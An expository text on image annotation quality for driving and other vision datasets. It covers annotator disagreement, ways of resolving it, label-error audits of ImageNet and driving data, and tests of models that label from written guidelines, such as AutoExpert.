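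How closely annotators agree depends partly on how much of an object they can see. For *How perfect can we reasonably expect annotations to be?*, an undated report by the annotation company Kognic, 14 professional annotators drew boxes around the same 2,500 or so objects in 200 driving images. Kognic averaged the 14 boxes for each object and measured how far each annotator's edges were from the average. For fully visible objects, an edge rarely differed from the average by more than 2 pixels. The largest deviations, up to about 400 pixels, came from objects cut off by the image border or hidden behind something else.

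Disagreements about cut-off objects and hidden objects need different remedies. Annotators disagreed about cut-off objects because they had to guess how far a car continued outside the picture, and Kognic points out that a guideline can avoid this by having them stop at the border. For hidden objects, Kognic sees no remedy except another source of information, such as a second camera or lidar. Extra frames or sensors can show that missing evidence caused the disagreement, even if the team doesn't use them for the final label, for instance because the detector won't have them.

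An error of two pixels is large for a small object. The full-extent box of the pedestrian 20 meters away measures 90 by 37 pixels. A box 2 pixels too small on each side has an IoU of only 0.85 with the correct one, and a box 1 pixel too small on each side has an IoU of 0.92. A careful annotator could therefore fail the sample test in the DARS template, which requires 0.95, on a person in full view.

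Contested cases are easy to confuse with missing rules, because the guideline gives no answer in either. If the safety engineer responsible for emergency braking says that the woman on the café chair counts as a pedestrian, since she might stand up and step into the road, the guideline only lacked a rule. But if a second team uses the same labels to count passers-by and wants her left out, a new rule will make the annotators agree while making the labels wrong for one team. The dataset then needs two classes, or an attribute that lets each team include or exclude people like her.

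People who work in the field don't always separate these causes. A rule can be clear even when the image doesn't show whether it applies, yet a quality expert interviewed for *RE for AI in Practice* said that unambiguous annotation requirements are impossible because images are inherently ambiguous. *Data Annotation Quality Problems in AI-Enabled Perception System Development* (2025) classifies disagreement as a type of error and attributes it to subjective judgment, ambiguous guidelines or inconsistent interpretation. This classification doesn't fit the dark shape at dusk, where two competent people may give different answers without either making a mistake.

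A quicker method is to ask the annotators why they disagreed. For *ToxiREX* (2026), a dataset about toxic online comments, the annotators reviewed their disagreements and sorted them by cause. They had given identical answers for between 34% and 82% of the comments, depending on the question. After they corrected slips and counted differing answers as agreement when they considered them equally right, agreement was at least 72% for every question. Most of the remaining disagreements came from different readings of the comment. A driving team could do the same with 30 disputed figures in an afternoon, though annotators may be more willing to call a disagreement subjective than to admit a slip.

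### High agreement on a wrong answer

If the engineer had written the opposite rule, that people pushing bicycles are *not* pedestrians, Ana and Ben would have agreed on 120 pedestrians and 72 others. Kappa would have been about 0.92, slightly higher than with the first rule, but only because moving figures into the less common class lowers the agreement expected by chance. An engineer who chose between the rules by kappa would therefore pick the second, which may lead the planning software to predict that a walking person will move at a cyclist's speed.

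In *BMD-45* (2026), a dataset of vehicles in traffic-camera images, annotators agreed strongly with each other, but their combined labels often differed from those of experts. Between three and nine people labeled each image, and Fleiss' kappa, a version of kappa for more than two annotators, was about 0.86 for the vehicle classes. Compared with the expert labels, the combined labels had 78.4% true positives, 5.9% false positives and 15.7% false negatives. These figures add up to 100%, so they appear to be shares of all boxes. If so, the combined labels missed about one in six of the vehicles the experts marked.

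The two results are compatible because this kappa measures agreement only on the classes that annotators chose, and a vehicle that nobody boxed has no class. The annotators also started from boxes already in the image, which they could adjust but did not delete. If everyone begins with the same suggestions, some of their agreement comes from the suggestions. Working independently doesn't entirely remove the problem, since people who have studied the same guideline will all leave out whoever it excludes.

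Other recent driving datasets show that how much annotators appear to disagree depends heavily on what a team decides to measure. In *CoLT-Drive* (2026), three annotators listed the acceptable actions for a car facing an obstacle. Their lists were identical for 78.5% of 1,768 scenes, and reviewers settled on a common answer for the other 380. The lists differed in 20.7% of scenes with people or animals, yet alpha for those scenes was 0.82, which indicates very good agreement. Alpha was that high because overlapping lists received partial credit.

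*BD-HazardVLM* (2026), which covers road hazards in Bangladesh, reports no agreement figure. Four students labeled 125 images each, then two team members reviewed all 500 and settled doubtful cases by discussion. The paper acknowledges that this was a review rather than independent repeat labeling, and advises against treating labels such as severity as a human consensus. Reviewers who see the first label may accept it, so this procedure is better at catching slips than at finding ambiguous rules.

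Without repeated labels, manufacturers also can't tell how much of the inconsistency in their annotations a better guideline would remove. *Automotive Perception Software Development* (Heyn, Habibullah and colleagues, 2023) identified inconsistent manual annotation and missing guidelines as the most critical problems in specifying annotations, based on the impressions of 19 people interviewed at five companies in the Swedish car industry.

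### Experiments with the instructions

The best evidence that instructions change labels comes from *Labeling instructions matter in biomedical image analysis*, in which 156 professional annotators and 708 crowdworkers outlined instruments in images from bowel surgery. The researchers chose 234 images, about half at random and the rest by hand to cover simple views and difficulties such as blur, poor light and crossing instruments. At each of five providers (four companies and the crowdsourcing platform Mechanical Turk), annotators labeled every image four times under each of three sets of instructions, producing 14,040 labeled images.

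The shortest of the three versions of the instructions had 168 words on seven slides. The second had 446 words and added counterexamples and unusual cases. The third had 961 words and included pictures. Each annotator used only one version. The researchers scored the outlines with the Dice coefficient, which is twice the area that two outlines share divided by the sum of their areas. A score of zero, usually the result of a missed instrument, counted as a severe error.

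The longer text alone made no significant difference. With pictures, the number of severe errors fell at all five providers, by a median of 34% compared with the longer text, and the spread of the scores shrank. The odds of a severe error with pictures were 0.37 times those under the shortest instructions. The pictures mainly helped annotators recognize instruments in difficult images. They did not significantly improve the outline once an annotator had found the instrument.

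The result is often a good reason to add pictures to a guideline, but the experiment doesn't isolate their effect. The illustrated version also had more than twice as many words as the text-only one and covered additional rare cases. The experiment used a single dataset, and finding metal instruments inside a body is a different task from deciding who is a pedestrian. A follow-up, *Quality Assured* (2024), tested whether the companies' own quality checks could make up for poor instructions. The checks brought only small gains, and annotators with illustrated instructions did much better than annotators who had weaker instructions and a colleague checking their work.

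Text alone made a large difference in an experiment on hate speech. Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2021), in *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks*, randomly divided 60 people into three groups of 20 and had all of them label the same 200 Twitter posts as hateful or not:

| Instructions | Agreement | Fleiss' kappa |
|---|---|---|
| "Do you personally feel this post is hateful?" | 73.9% | 0.20 |
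| Criteria for hate speech, with a detailed guideline | 93.7% | 0.78 |
| Criteria for hate speech, with only a short definition | 72.5% | 0.15 |

The first group agreed on nearly three-quarters of the posts, but a kappa of 0.20 implies that they would have agreed on about two-thirds by chance. The group with a short definition did no better, which suggests that its members relied on their own opinions.

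The annotators in these experiments were uncertain about different things, so the results only seem to disagree about the value of detailed written instructions. People differ over what counts as hateful, and a written rule can settle that. Nearly everyone agrees on what a surgical instrument is, but one can be hard to recognize through blur or shadow, and there a picture is more useful than another definition. A guideline for labeling driving scenes needs both a written rule for a person pushing a bicycle and pictures of pedestrians at dusk.

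### When experts still disagree

Annotators with training and good instructions don't always agree. LIDC-IDRI, a collection of 1,018 lung scans that Armato, McLennan and colleagues described in 2011, was designed to preserve disagreements between radiologists. Four radiologists read each scan independently. Each then saw the others' marks without names and could revise their own, but they didn't have to reach a consensus. At least one radiologist marked 2,669 spots as nodules of 3 millimeters or more. All four did so for only 928, or 35%.

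In the second round, radiologists who had overlooked a spot could see a colleague's mark and correct the slip, so the remaining differences are more likely to reflect judgment about what the spot was or whether it reached 3 millimeters. These differences also have a large effect on the ground truth. A program that finds exactly the 928 unanimous nodules has a recall of 1.0 if a nodule needs four votes to count and 0.35 if it needs only one.

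*SAM 3* (Carion, Gustafson and colleagues, 2025) deals with disagreement on a much larger scale. It presents a model from Meta that outlines every object in an image that matches a short phrase, such as "yellow school bus". Users can enter almost any phrase, so no guideline can define them all. "Mouse" may mean an animal or a computer accessory, people differ over what is "cozy", a "mirror" may or may not include its frame, and blur can hide where an object ends.

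For the main test set, three annotators independently outlined whatever they thought each phrase referred to. The team measured their agreement with a single score that reflects both whether they agreed the object was present and how well their outlines matched. A randomly chosen pair of annotators scored 55.5 out of 100, while the two who agreed best on each image scored 76.2. The model's scoring is similarly lenient, because the program compares its output with all three sets of outlines and keeps the best result.

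The best-pair figure is an upper bound on human performance. When three people answer yes or no to whether an object is present, at least two always agree, so choosing the best pair removes almost all disagreement about presence. This raised that component of the score from 0.87 to 0.99. About 84% of the phrases in the test set name absent objects, chosen because the model was likely to report them anyway. Carion and colleagues collected only one label for each of these phrases because three would have cost too much, and they estimated human error from a sample. Most of the test set therefore has no record of disagreement between annotators.

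Counting an output as correct if it matches any expert's answer makes sense for an image editor, where a user who wanted a mirror without its frame can correct the outline. It would be a poor rule for a pedestrian detector. If two experts draw a box around a figure at the roadside and a third sees nobody, a detector that reports nothing loses no points because it matches the third expert.

### Settling on one label or keeping them all

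Röttger and colleagues distinguish two kinds of annotation. In prescriptive annotation, annotators apply a single view set by the guideline. In descriptive annotation, they give their own views, and the dataset records how these vary. Either can be useful, but a team that never chooses between them ends up with labels that represent neither a consistent rule nor a proper survey of opinion.

Driving datasets are prescriptive in this sense, because a car company wants all annotators to apply one concept of "pedestrian" rather than their own. Projects usually achieve this through adjudication, in which a senior annotator, a vote or a discussion settles each disputed label. If the decision is written down, annotators can apply it to new images, and outsiders can read it and object. Röttger and colleagues regard disagreement in a prescriptive project as a sign that annotators misapplied the guideline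 or that the guideline is inadequate. Neither explanation covers images that are too dark for anyone to be sure what they show.

Contradictory labels also limit the score that a detector can reach. A detector that calls all 22 people pushing bicycles pedestrians matches Ana's original labels in 16 cases and Ben's in only 6, though it is consistent. *Label Convergence* (2024) uses images that several people labeled to estimate this limit for existing datasets. Tschirschwitz and Rodehorst report that current detectors already score within the estimated range, so a slightly higher score may show only that a detector has learned the habits of particular annotators.

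The case against adjudication is that it discards information, because a vote of three to two produces the same label as a vote of five to nothing. In *Human uncertainty makes classification more robust* (2019), Peterson, Battleday and colleagues tested training on the full distribution of judgments instead. For their dataset, CIFAR-10H, they collected about 50 judgments for each of the 10,000 test images in CIFAR-10, a set of tiny pictures of animals and vehicles. If 30 of 50 people saw a cat and 20 saw a dog, the training label was 0.6 cat and 0.4 dog. Compared with networks trained on single labels, networks trained on these distributions did better on images from other datasets and were harder to fool with small, deliberate changes to the image. The pictures measure only 32 by 32 pixels, so much of the disagreement probably came from missing detail. This makes CIFAR-10H a favorable case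 for keeping the distribution, because the annotators' doubt was about what the picture showed.

Disagreement between annotators can affect whether a self-driving car brakes. Suppose four of ten annotators think a dark shape is a person. A majority vote labels it "no person", which trains the network to be confident that the road is clear. If hitting someone is 100 times as bad as braking for nothing, the car should brake whenever the probability of a person exceeds about 1%, so it would have braked if the network had learned the annotators' 40%.

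Annotators can all make the same mistake, so the share of votes for a label isn't the probability that it is correct. If ten people misread the same shadow, their votes may show complete certainty. Finding out how often ambiguous shapes are people requires checking a sample against lidar or later frames. Keeping the distribution of votes is also the wrong response when annotators disagree because a rule is unclear. The network would learn to be unsure about someone in full view, as it would from merged datasets that class e-scooter riders differently. A sentence in the guideline could settle the matter.

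Some teams avoid the choice by removing doubtful cases. *nuReasoning* (2026), a dataset of unusual driving situations, drops examples that remain ambiguous after two expert reviews instead of forcing a label on them. Schwirten and colleagues tested what removal does to a pedestrian detector. Their measure of ambiguity uses answers to the question whether a figure is human, where annotators can say yes, no or "can't tell":

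ambiguity = 1 − (share who gave a definite answer) × 2 × |share of "yes" among those − 0.5|

If seven of ten people answer yes, one answers no and two can't tell, the ambiguity is 1 − 0.8 × 2 × |0.875 − 0.5| = 0.4. It reaches 1 if the definite answers are evenly split or if nobody can tell.

Researchers removed figures with an ambiguity of 0.65 or more from the training images of EuroCity Persons, a European pedestrian dataset. The detector then produced fewer false alarms and did better on most parts of the benchmark, but it missed slightly more people and did worse on heavily occluded ones. Ambiguous figures are often occluded, so the researchers had removed many of the examples from which the detector could have learned to find people behind cars. The evidence is also weaker because the dataset has only one published label per figure and a program estimated how annotators would have answered.

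The choice between one label and many therefore depends on why the annotators disagreed. Adjudication works when an annotator made a mistake or the guideline has a gap, while a distribution of labels is more useful when the image is ambiguous. When the concept itself is contested, averaging the answers would hide a decision that the people responsible for the system still have to make. An engineer can follow this advice only if the dataset keeps the individual answers and the reason for each disagreement. Collecting many answers per image is expensive. Fifty judgments for each of the 93,000 images in nuImages would come to 4.65 million. Relabeling a random sample of 1,000 images five times each would take 5,000 judgments and show which rules annotators read differently, though the sample would probably contain few wheelchair users.

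## Label errors and the standard they are judged by

Comparing annotators shows where their labels differ. An auditor can call labels in a finished dataset wrong only by comparing them with a separate standard. Her choice of standard bears on whether labels can serve as a detector's specification.

### The argument from label error

The case against treating the labels as the specification has two premises:

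1. If the labels were the specification, no label could be wrong, because "correct" would simply mean "as labeled".
2. People do find wrong labels, and others who look at the same image often agree with them.

So these people judge the labels by some other standard, which could be the guideline, what its author intended, or the world. The table applies each standard to three kinds of error.

| Error | Guideline | Author's intent | World |
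|---|---|---|---|
| A motorcycle has no box | wrong, if the guideline asks for motorcycles | wrong, if the author wanted motorcycles found | a motorcycle was there |
| A fly has the label "bee" | wrong | wrong | the insect is a fly |
| A box leaves out the cyclist because an older rule said so | right under the old version, wrong under the new | depends on why the rule changed | doesn't settle it |

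The motorcycle example comes from *Finding Label and Model Errors in Perception Data With Learned Observation Assertions* (Kang, Arechiga and colleagues, 2022). Other vehicles hid the motorcycle for most of the recording, and the annotators overlooked it. To call the missing box an error, an auditor must know that the motorcycle was there and that the annotators had been asked to box motorcycles, since the road also contained things they hadn't been asked to box.

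*When does dough become a bagel?* (Vasudevan, Caine and colleagues, 2022) includes a photograph labeled "bee" that shows a bee fly, which is a kind of fly. The correction came from knowledge of insects, which an annotator who couldn't tell a bee fly from a bee wouldn't have gained by rereading the instructions.

In the case of the outdated rule, the street and the photograph have not changed, and the annotator followed the guideline. If the guideline's author always wanted the rider included but worded the rule badly, the old box was wrong from the start. But if the planning software changed and now needs the rider's outline, the box was right when the annotator drew it. The rationale field in the DARS template would help an auditor tell which of these happened. *RE for AI in Practice* reports that rules often change mid-project without updated documentation, so annotators may keep drawing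 such boxes.

One could treat the whole set of labels as the specification and call a single label wrong when it clashes with the pattern of the others. This standard explains how a program can find errors without reading a guideline, but it also rejects correct labels for unusual objects and misses mistakes that all the annotators share. If all the annotators had overlooked wheelchair users except one, who boxed a single user, her box would count as the error.

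A better reply is to accept the argument and treat the labels as a fallible record of the specification, much as minutes are a record of what a committee decided. Minutes can contain a wrong figure, and people still consult them to find out what the committee agreed. This view explains why it makes sense to correct labels, and it fits nuScenes, where people can compare the labels with a written guideline. It is less helpful when nobody wrote the decisions down, because the labels are then nearly the only evidence of what they were. Training also uses only the labels, so the network is fitted to the errors in them as well as to the specification.

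### Missing and phantom boxes in driving data

Kang and colleagues worked with a large developer of self-driving cars that bought its labels from outside companies. Its experts could not afford to check every scene, so the researchers wrote a program, Fixy, to tell them where to look. Fixy runs a lidar detector over a scene and links the boxes that seem to show the same object over time. To find objects that annotators missed completely, it discards every object with a human label and ranks the rest by how typical their size and speed are of objects in existing labels. In the paper's example, a detected truck gets 0.37 and 0.39 for its volume in two successive frames and 0.21 for its speed, so its score is

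(ln 0.37 + ln 0.39 + ln 0.21) / 3 ≈ −1.17.

A higher score means the object is more plausible, and so more likely to be missing from the labels. An expert then looks at the highest-scoring objects.

The researchers applied Fixy to 46 scenes from a public dataset released by the ride-hailing company Lyft. They also searched by hand, and found errors in 32 of the scenes. About 69% of Fixy's top ten candidates were real omissions, compared with 32–39% for a simpler hand-written check. The team also exhaustively searched one 15-second scene of its own and found 24 objects that were never labeled. Fixy had found 18 of them. The motorcycle was visible for less than a second, close to the car, and the developer's first internal audit had missed it too.

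The figure of 32 scenes out of 46 counts a scene with one missing box the same as a scene with fifty, so it is not an error rate. Outsiders also cannot always tell whether a box is missing by mistake or because the guidelines excluded the object. But some of the unlabeled vehicles in the Lyft data were moving and within 20 meters of the recording car, and it is hard to imagine a guideline for driving data that would exclude them.

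The opposite error is a box that contains no object. When Ma and colleagues prepared the lidar dataset PandaSet for their tests of automatic annotation, they noticed many "ghosting" boxes that matched no object in the camera images, and others that were misaligned with them. They re-annotated 200 frames, using 8 to tune their methods and 192 to test them. An empty-looking box isn't always a mistake, since a guideline might tell annotators to keep boxing a pedestrian while he walks behind a van. If the sensors are badly calibrated, a box can fit the lidar points well but miss the object in the camera image. The label is then useless for training a camera-based detector, even though the annotator did nothing wrong.

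### Eighteen kinds of annotation error

People who work with driving data use "annotation error" for much more than a bad box. *Data Annotation Quality Problems in AI-Enabled Perception System Development* draws on the same group of 20 experts as *RE for AI in Practice*. The researchers sorted about 1,050 interview passages into 64 candidate problems, dropped those with three mentions or fewer, and kept 18:

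| Dimension | Errors |
|---|---|
| Completeness | missing attributes; no feedback loop from reviews to annotators; gaps in privacy and legal compliance; missing edge cases; too many scenes of one kind (selection bias); poorly synchronized or calibrated sensors |
| Accuracy | wrong class; badly drawn box; wrong level of detail; insufficient guidance; systematic bias |
| Consistency | disagreement between annotators; ambiguous instructions; annotators who don't know the purpose; information lost between teams; too little review and record-keeping; no shared standards; labels that don't line up across sensors |

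A wrong class is a fault in a label, ambiguous instructions are a fault in the guideline, and too little review is a fault in how the company works. Listing them together helps an engineer trace a bad label to its cause, but adding them up would make little sense because one ambiguous instruction can produce a thousand wrong labels.

The dimensions also rely on different standards. The study defines accuracy as how closely a label matches real-world conditions, and consistency as whether different annotators or tools would label the same thing the same way. One interviewee's team had used a list of classes from the United States that didn't include trams. If annotators in a European city all labeled trams as buses, their labels would be consistent and would follow the list as well as possible, but the error in the list would make them all inaccurate.

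How much a label error matters can depend on what the labels are for. A testing expert at a car maker warned against "optimistic" boxes, because underestimating an object's size causes trouble in collision avoidance. Suppose a car is 4 meters long and two annotators give its length as 3.8 and 4.2 meters. Both are 20 centimeters off, but software that relies on the shorter box may plan a path that clips the bumper.

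Four practitioners reviewed the list, and one compared it to the catalogues of possible failures that safety engineers keep for mechanical parts. The reviewers also named serious problems that interviewees had rarely mentioned, such as tired annotators and poor automatic labels for annotators to correct. The cutoff for the list was based on how often experts mentioned a problem, which is a weak guide to how dangerous it is.

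### Audits of ImageNet

Researchers have audited ImageNet, which has more than a million photographs in 1,000 classes, more thoroughly than any other image dataset. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) describes how a yearly contest on these images became the measure of progress in image recognition. The best reported error rate, with five guesses allowed per image, fell from 28.2% in 2010 to 3.57% in 2015. As programs improved, label errors accounted for a larger share of their apparent mistakes.

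Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021), in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, audited ten widely used test sets of images, text and sound. For each item, a trained model estimated the probability of every class, and a program calculated

margin = probability of the given label − highest probability of any other class.

If a photograph labeled "tiger" gets a score of 0.1 for tiger and 0.8 for cheetah, its margin is 0.1 − 0.8 = −0.7. The program estimated how many labels were wrong and flagged that many items, starting with the lowest margins. Five crowdworkers then reviewed each flagged item, except in the two largest datasets, where only a sample of the flagged items was reviewed. An item counted as an error if fewer than three of the five confirmed the given label.

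On average, the workers rejected 51% of the flagged labels, so nearly half of the labels that clashed with the pattern were acceptable. The estimated error rate averaged at least 3.3%, ranging from 0.15% for a set of handwritten digits to about 10% for a set of sketches. Researchers usually test their networks on ImageNet's 50,000 validation images, of which 2,916, or 5.8%, were counted as mislabeled. The workers agreed on the program's suggested replacement for 1,428 of these and said that both labels fitted for 597. For the other 891, they either rejected both labels or could not agree.

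Experts then reviewed a smaller sample, spending about 67 seconds per image compared with the crowdworkers' 5. They found fault with 16% of the labels that the program had not flagged, which led Northcutt and colleagues to estimate that ImageNet's true error rate was closer to 20%. For more than half of the unflagged labels they faulted, however, the experts thought that the given label and another one both fit. ImageNet's annotators were asked only whether a photograph contained a certain object, so these labels are correct by that instruction. They count as errors only if a label must cover everything in the photograph. Excluding them lowers the estimate to about 11%.

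Vasudevan and colleagues studied a strong network's apparent mistakes on 20,000 validation images for which earlier researchers had recorded all acceptable labels. Five reviewers examined each of the 676 answers counted as wrong and discussed the ones they disagreed on. They concluded that in 298 cases (44%) the network was right, the answer was unclear, or the label was faulty. With these cases reassessed, the same network's accuracy rose from 96.3% to 97.9%.

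For one photograph, the network answered "taxi", though only the car's yellow color suggested one. The reviewers settled the question by recognizing a bridge in the background, working out which city it was in, and finding pictures of that city's taxis with the same model and style of license plate. Research like this could not settle the case in the paper's title, where the label was "dough" and the network answered "bagel". Everyone could see that the photograph showed an unbaked bagel, but the reviewers needed a rule on whether that counts as a bagel.

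The reviewers took their rules partly from an earlier team's labeling guide and partly from the labeled images themselves. To find the limits of a class, they looked through its validation images, and they followed those images even when the images conflicted with the dictionary definition or their own idea of the class. The labels they were auditing therefore helped set the standard for the audit. This is reasonable as long as most labels in a class are right, because reviewers can then spot the wrong ones by comparing them with the rest. But if annotators had consistently misunderstood a class, the reviewers would have adopted that misunderstanding as its definition. The reviewers also looked only at images where a network had disagreed with the label, so they couldn't find errors that the network shared.

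Their search found that exact copies of 797 validation images are also in the training set, each with a different label there. No program that gives one answer per image can satisfy both labels, which is a more basic problem for anyone who takes ImageNet's labels as a specification. The reviewers had full lists of acceptable labels for 331 of the training copies, and for 219 of them the training label was acceptable too. Most of these contradictions therefore come from requiring a single label for an image that several labels fit.

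### A rule that nobody wrote

Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2020), in *From ImageNet to Image Classification*, trace such problems to how ImageNet's creators collected its images. The creators took class names from WordNet, searched for them on image search engines, and labeled each image with its search term. Annotators then saw a grid of images with a description of one class and selected those that contained an object of that class. The instructions told them to ignore other objects, and they never learned what the other 999 classes were.

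Tsipras and colleagues repeated this task with 10,000 validation images but asked about several possible labels for each. For nearly 40% of the images, annotators accepted some other label at least as often as the official one. When other annotators saw the likely labels side by side and had to choose one for the main object, they chose far fewer labels. An annotator's "yes" to a proposed label is therefore weak evidence that it is the best one.

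More than a fifth of the images, 2,156 in all, contained objects from at least two classes. In 650 of these, most annotators thought that the official label did not name the main object. One example is "pickelhaube", the spiked helmet of the old German army. A search for the word finds soldiers wearing the helmet, and annotators correctly confirm that it is there, but people asked to name the main object choose "military uniform". Networks trained on ImageNet still tend to answer "pickelhaube", which is scored as correct. Tsipras and colleagues suggest that the networks have learned a quirk of the dataset, in which images labeled "pickelhaube" often show uniforms but images labeled "military uniform" rarely show the helmet.

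To match ImageNet's labels, a program must in effect name what the person using the search engine was looking for. No guideline contained this rule and no annotator applied it. An auditor who checks labels one by one won't find it, because the label "pickelhaube" is correct for every image in question.

Beyer, Hénaff and colleagues show in *Are we done with ImageNet?* (2020) how well networks learned to follow ImageNet's labeling standard. They had several networks propose labels for the validation images and kept the official label where all the networks agreed with it. For the other 24,889 images, five annotators judged the proposed labels, viewing up to eight at a time. This produced 57,553 labels for 46,837 images. The researchers dropped the remaining images because none of their labels survived.

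Photographs of a desktop computer usually also show a monitor, a keyboard and a desk, which are all ImageNet classes. A program that named one of the acceptable objects at random would match the official label "desktop computer" about 30% of the time, but two strong networks matched it 71% of the time. This may be partly because they favored the most prominent object, as the search engines may have done. That can't be the whole explanation, because the networks Tsipras and colleagues tested also matched the label much more often than chance when annotators considered something else the main object.

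Driving data can acquire unwritten rules in the same way. Annotators often start from boxes drawn by a detector. One researcher interviewed for *Data Annotation Quality Problems in AI-Enabled Perception System Development* described annotators trusting these suggestions too much. If the detector never draws a box around a person sitting on the ground, and annotators only correct the boxes it draws, the next detector trained on those labels will learn to ignore such people.

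### Corrections that change the ranking

Engineers use test labels to choose between networks, so an error matters most when it changes which one comes out ahead. Beyer and colleagues scored the same networks against the official labels and against their new ones, counting an answer as correct if it was among the acceptable labels:

| | Official labels | New labels |
|---|---|---|
| NoisyStudent-L2 | 88.38% | 90.55% |
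| BiT-L | 87.55% | 90.54% |
| The official labels themselves | 100% | 90.02% |
| ResNet-50 | 76.10% | 82.94% |
| SimCLR | 76.56% | 82.82% |

NoisyStudent-L2 and BiT-L agree with the new annotators slightly more often than the official labels do. BiT-L may have had an advantage because it helped propose the new labels, but NoisyStudent-L2 played no part in proposing them. Under the new labels, the 0.83-percentage-point gap between these two models almost disappears. ResNet-50 and SimCLR switch order, although the new difference of 0.12 points is only about 56 images.

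Northcutt and colleagues found a much larger reversal when they ranked 34 networks only on the ImageNet validation images whose labels they had corrected. The large network NASNet fell from first under the original labels to 29th under the corrected ones, and the small network ResNet-18 rose from last to first. The corrections hardly changed the ranking on the full validation set. One explanation for the reversal is that larger networks learn the annotators' systematic mistakes.

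How much this matters depends on the share *N* of test images that originally had a wrong label:

accuracy = (1 − *N*) × accuracy on the other images + *N* × accuracy on the corrected images

Suppose a large network scores 40% on images with corrected labels and 80% on the rest, while a small network scores 70% and 77%. If the corrected images make up 2.9% of the test set, as in ImageNet, the large network leads by 78.8% to 76.8%. Their scores are equal when the share is about 9%, and at 15% the small network leads by 76% to 74%. Northcutt and colleagues calculated that ResNet-18 would likewise overtake the larger ResNet-50 at 9%.

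The reversal is weaker evidence than it looks, because the suspicious ImageNet labels were found using a ResNet-50. An image entered the corrected group only if crowdworkers preferred that network's predicted label. ResNet-50 was therefore almost bound to do well on the group, where it rose from 20th to second, and the closely related ResNet-18 probably benefited too.

Missing boxes can change how detectors rank. Suppose a test set shows 200 pedestrians and the annotators overlooked 10 of them. Detector A finds 170 of the labeled pedestrians and 8 of the overlooked ones, while detector B finds 172 of the labeled ones and none of the overlooked ones. By the original labels, B has the higher recall, 90.5% to 89.5%, and A's eight detections of overlooked pedestrians count as false alarms. Once someone adds the missing boxes, A has the higher recall, 89% to 86%. A company that relied on the original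 labels would choose B, which misses all 10 of the pedestrians its annotators missed.

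## Models that label from the written instructions

If a guideline defined a concept completely, someone could reproduce the dataset's labels using only the guideline. Researchers can test this with a vision-language model, a network trained on very many images paired with text that can find what a phrase describes in an image. They give the model the instructions, have it label images that people have already labeled, and compare the two sets of boxes. The model has learned ordinary word meanings from the web, just as a new annotator knows them from daily life, so the test is most informative where a guideline departs from ordinary usage, as with the bicycle box that includes the rider.

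### What the model receives and how researchers score it

The simplest input is a list of class names, to which researchers can add descriptions, labeled example images, or both. Detectors such as GroundingDINO take short phrases and return boxes, each with a confidence value. General chat models such as Google's Gemini accept pages of text and write out the coordinates of the boxes. Researchers can put example images in the prompt or fine-tune the network on them, which means continuing its training with those images.

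Each of these fine-tuning images usually has boxes for only one class. An image that illustrates "police officer" may also show a car without a box, and an ordinary loss would train the network to treat the car as background. Ma and colleagues therefore calculate the loss only for the class that the image illustrates.

The usual score is average precision. Researchers sort all of a model's boxes for one class by confidence and work down the list. At each box that correctly finds another labeled object, they note the share of boxes so far that are correct. Average precision is the mean of these shares over all labeled objects, with zero for every object the model never found. Suppose an image shows four traffic cones and a model returns five boxes, of which the first, second and fourth are correct:

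average precision = (1/1 + 2/2 + 3/4 + 0) / 4 ≈ 0.69

Papers usually report this as 69. Mean average precision (mAP) is the mean over all classes, so debris counts as much as cars. Even a second human annotator wouldn't reach 100.

### AutoExpert

AutoExpert, which Ma and colleagues first posted in June 2025, tests whether models can draw three-dimensional boxes from the guidelines of nuScenes (18 classes) and PandaSet (25 classes). The researchers thought the pictures in the guidelines might be under copyright, so they selected four to eight clear example images per class from each dataset's training images. They also used a validation set of 570 other nuScenes frames, labeled by humans, to choose between versions of their method, and then tested it on 6,019 frames. They compare the validation set to an expert who supervises annotators. A real project would have such an expert, but the method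 still had much more information than a guideline provides.

The method has three steps:

1. *Find the object in the camera image.* OpenAI's GPT-4o receives the class description and the example images and suggests five terms. A program tries these terms and their combinations in GroundingDINO and keeps whatever works best on the validation set. "Police officer" becomes "law enforcement officer", and "child" becomes "single little short youth children". The researchers then fine-tune GroundingDINO on the example images.
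2. *Find its laser points.* A segmentation model outlines the object, and the known positions of the camera and lidar show which points fall inside the outline. Some of these points belong to other things, such as a wall visible through a car's windows.
3. *Place the box.* GPT-4o estimates the object's length, width and height and which side faces the camera. A program keeps that size fixed and tries many positions, looking for the highest value of

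share of the object's laser points inside the box + IoU(the box projected onto the image, the box from step 1).

A three-dimensional box counts as correct if its center is close enough to the labeled center on the ground. The score averages the results for limits of 0.5, 1, 2 and 4 meters. AutoExpert raised it from 12.1, the best result of the earlier methods in the comparison, to 25.4:

| Version | mAP in three dimensions |
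|---|---|
| Best earlier method, with the original class names | 12.1 |
| The same, with GroundingDINO as its image detector | 16.1 |
| Refined class names and fine-tuning on the examples | 18.2 |
| Estimated size for each object and a search for its position | 21.9 |
| Combined lidar scans and adjusted confidence values | 25.4 |

Only 2.1 of the 13.3 points came from giving the image detector better names and example images. The guideline's share may be somewhat larger, since GPT-4o also used the class descriptions to estimate average sizes. But most of the improvement came from a better detector and better geometry. On PandaSet, the score rose from 12.3 to 18.4.

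Human labels from another dataset did not transfer well either. Ma and colleagues trained a lidar detector on Argoverse 2, a driving dataset recorded with different lidar equipment, and it scored only 3.6 on nuScenes.

AutoExpert's average of 25.4 covers a wide range of scores, including 63.3 for adults, 43.9 for cars, 5.4 for children, 3.6 for police officers and 0.1 for debris. Some of the low scores may come from confusing different kinds of people, since a child labeled "adult" counts as both a missed child and a falsely detected adult. That mistake wouldn't lower the score in the official nuScenes benchmark, which merges the two classes. The 18 classes don't include wheelchairs, so the test doesn't cover wheelchair users.

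### The effect of words and the effect of pictures

Ma and colleagues also tested GroundingDINO with and without the refined names, and with and without fine-tuning on the example images. The table shows average precision for boxes in the camera image, where a correct box needs an IoU of 0.5:

| Class | Original name | Refined name | Original name, with images | Refined name, with images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
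| Emergency vehicle | 1.6 | 11.9 | 4.3 | 14.2 |
| Child | 0.9 | 6.6 | 1.1 | 5.2 |
| Personal mobility | 0.0 | 0.9 | 0.0 | 10.6 |
| Bicycle | 22.4 | 22.5 | 28.5 | 24.2 |
| Motorcycle | 21.7 | 20.8 | 36.4 | 31.5 |
| Adult | 23.5 | 23.9 | 36.9 | 31.8 |
| Debris | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.1 |
| All 18 classes | 16.9 | 18.2 | 20.0 | 20.8 |

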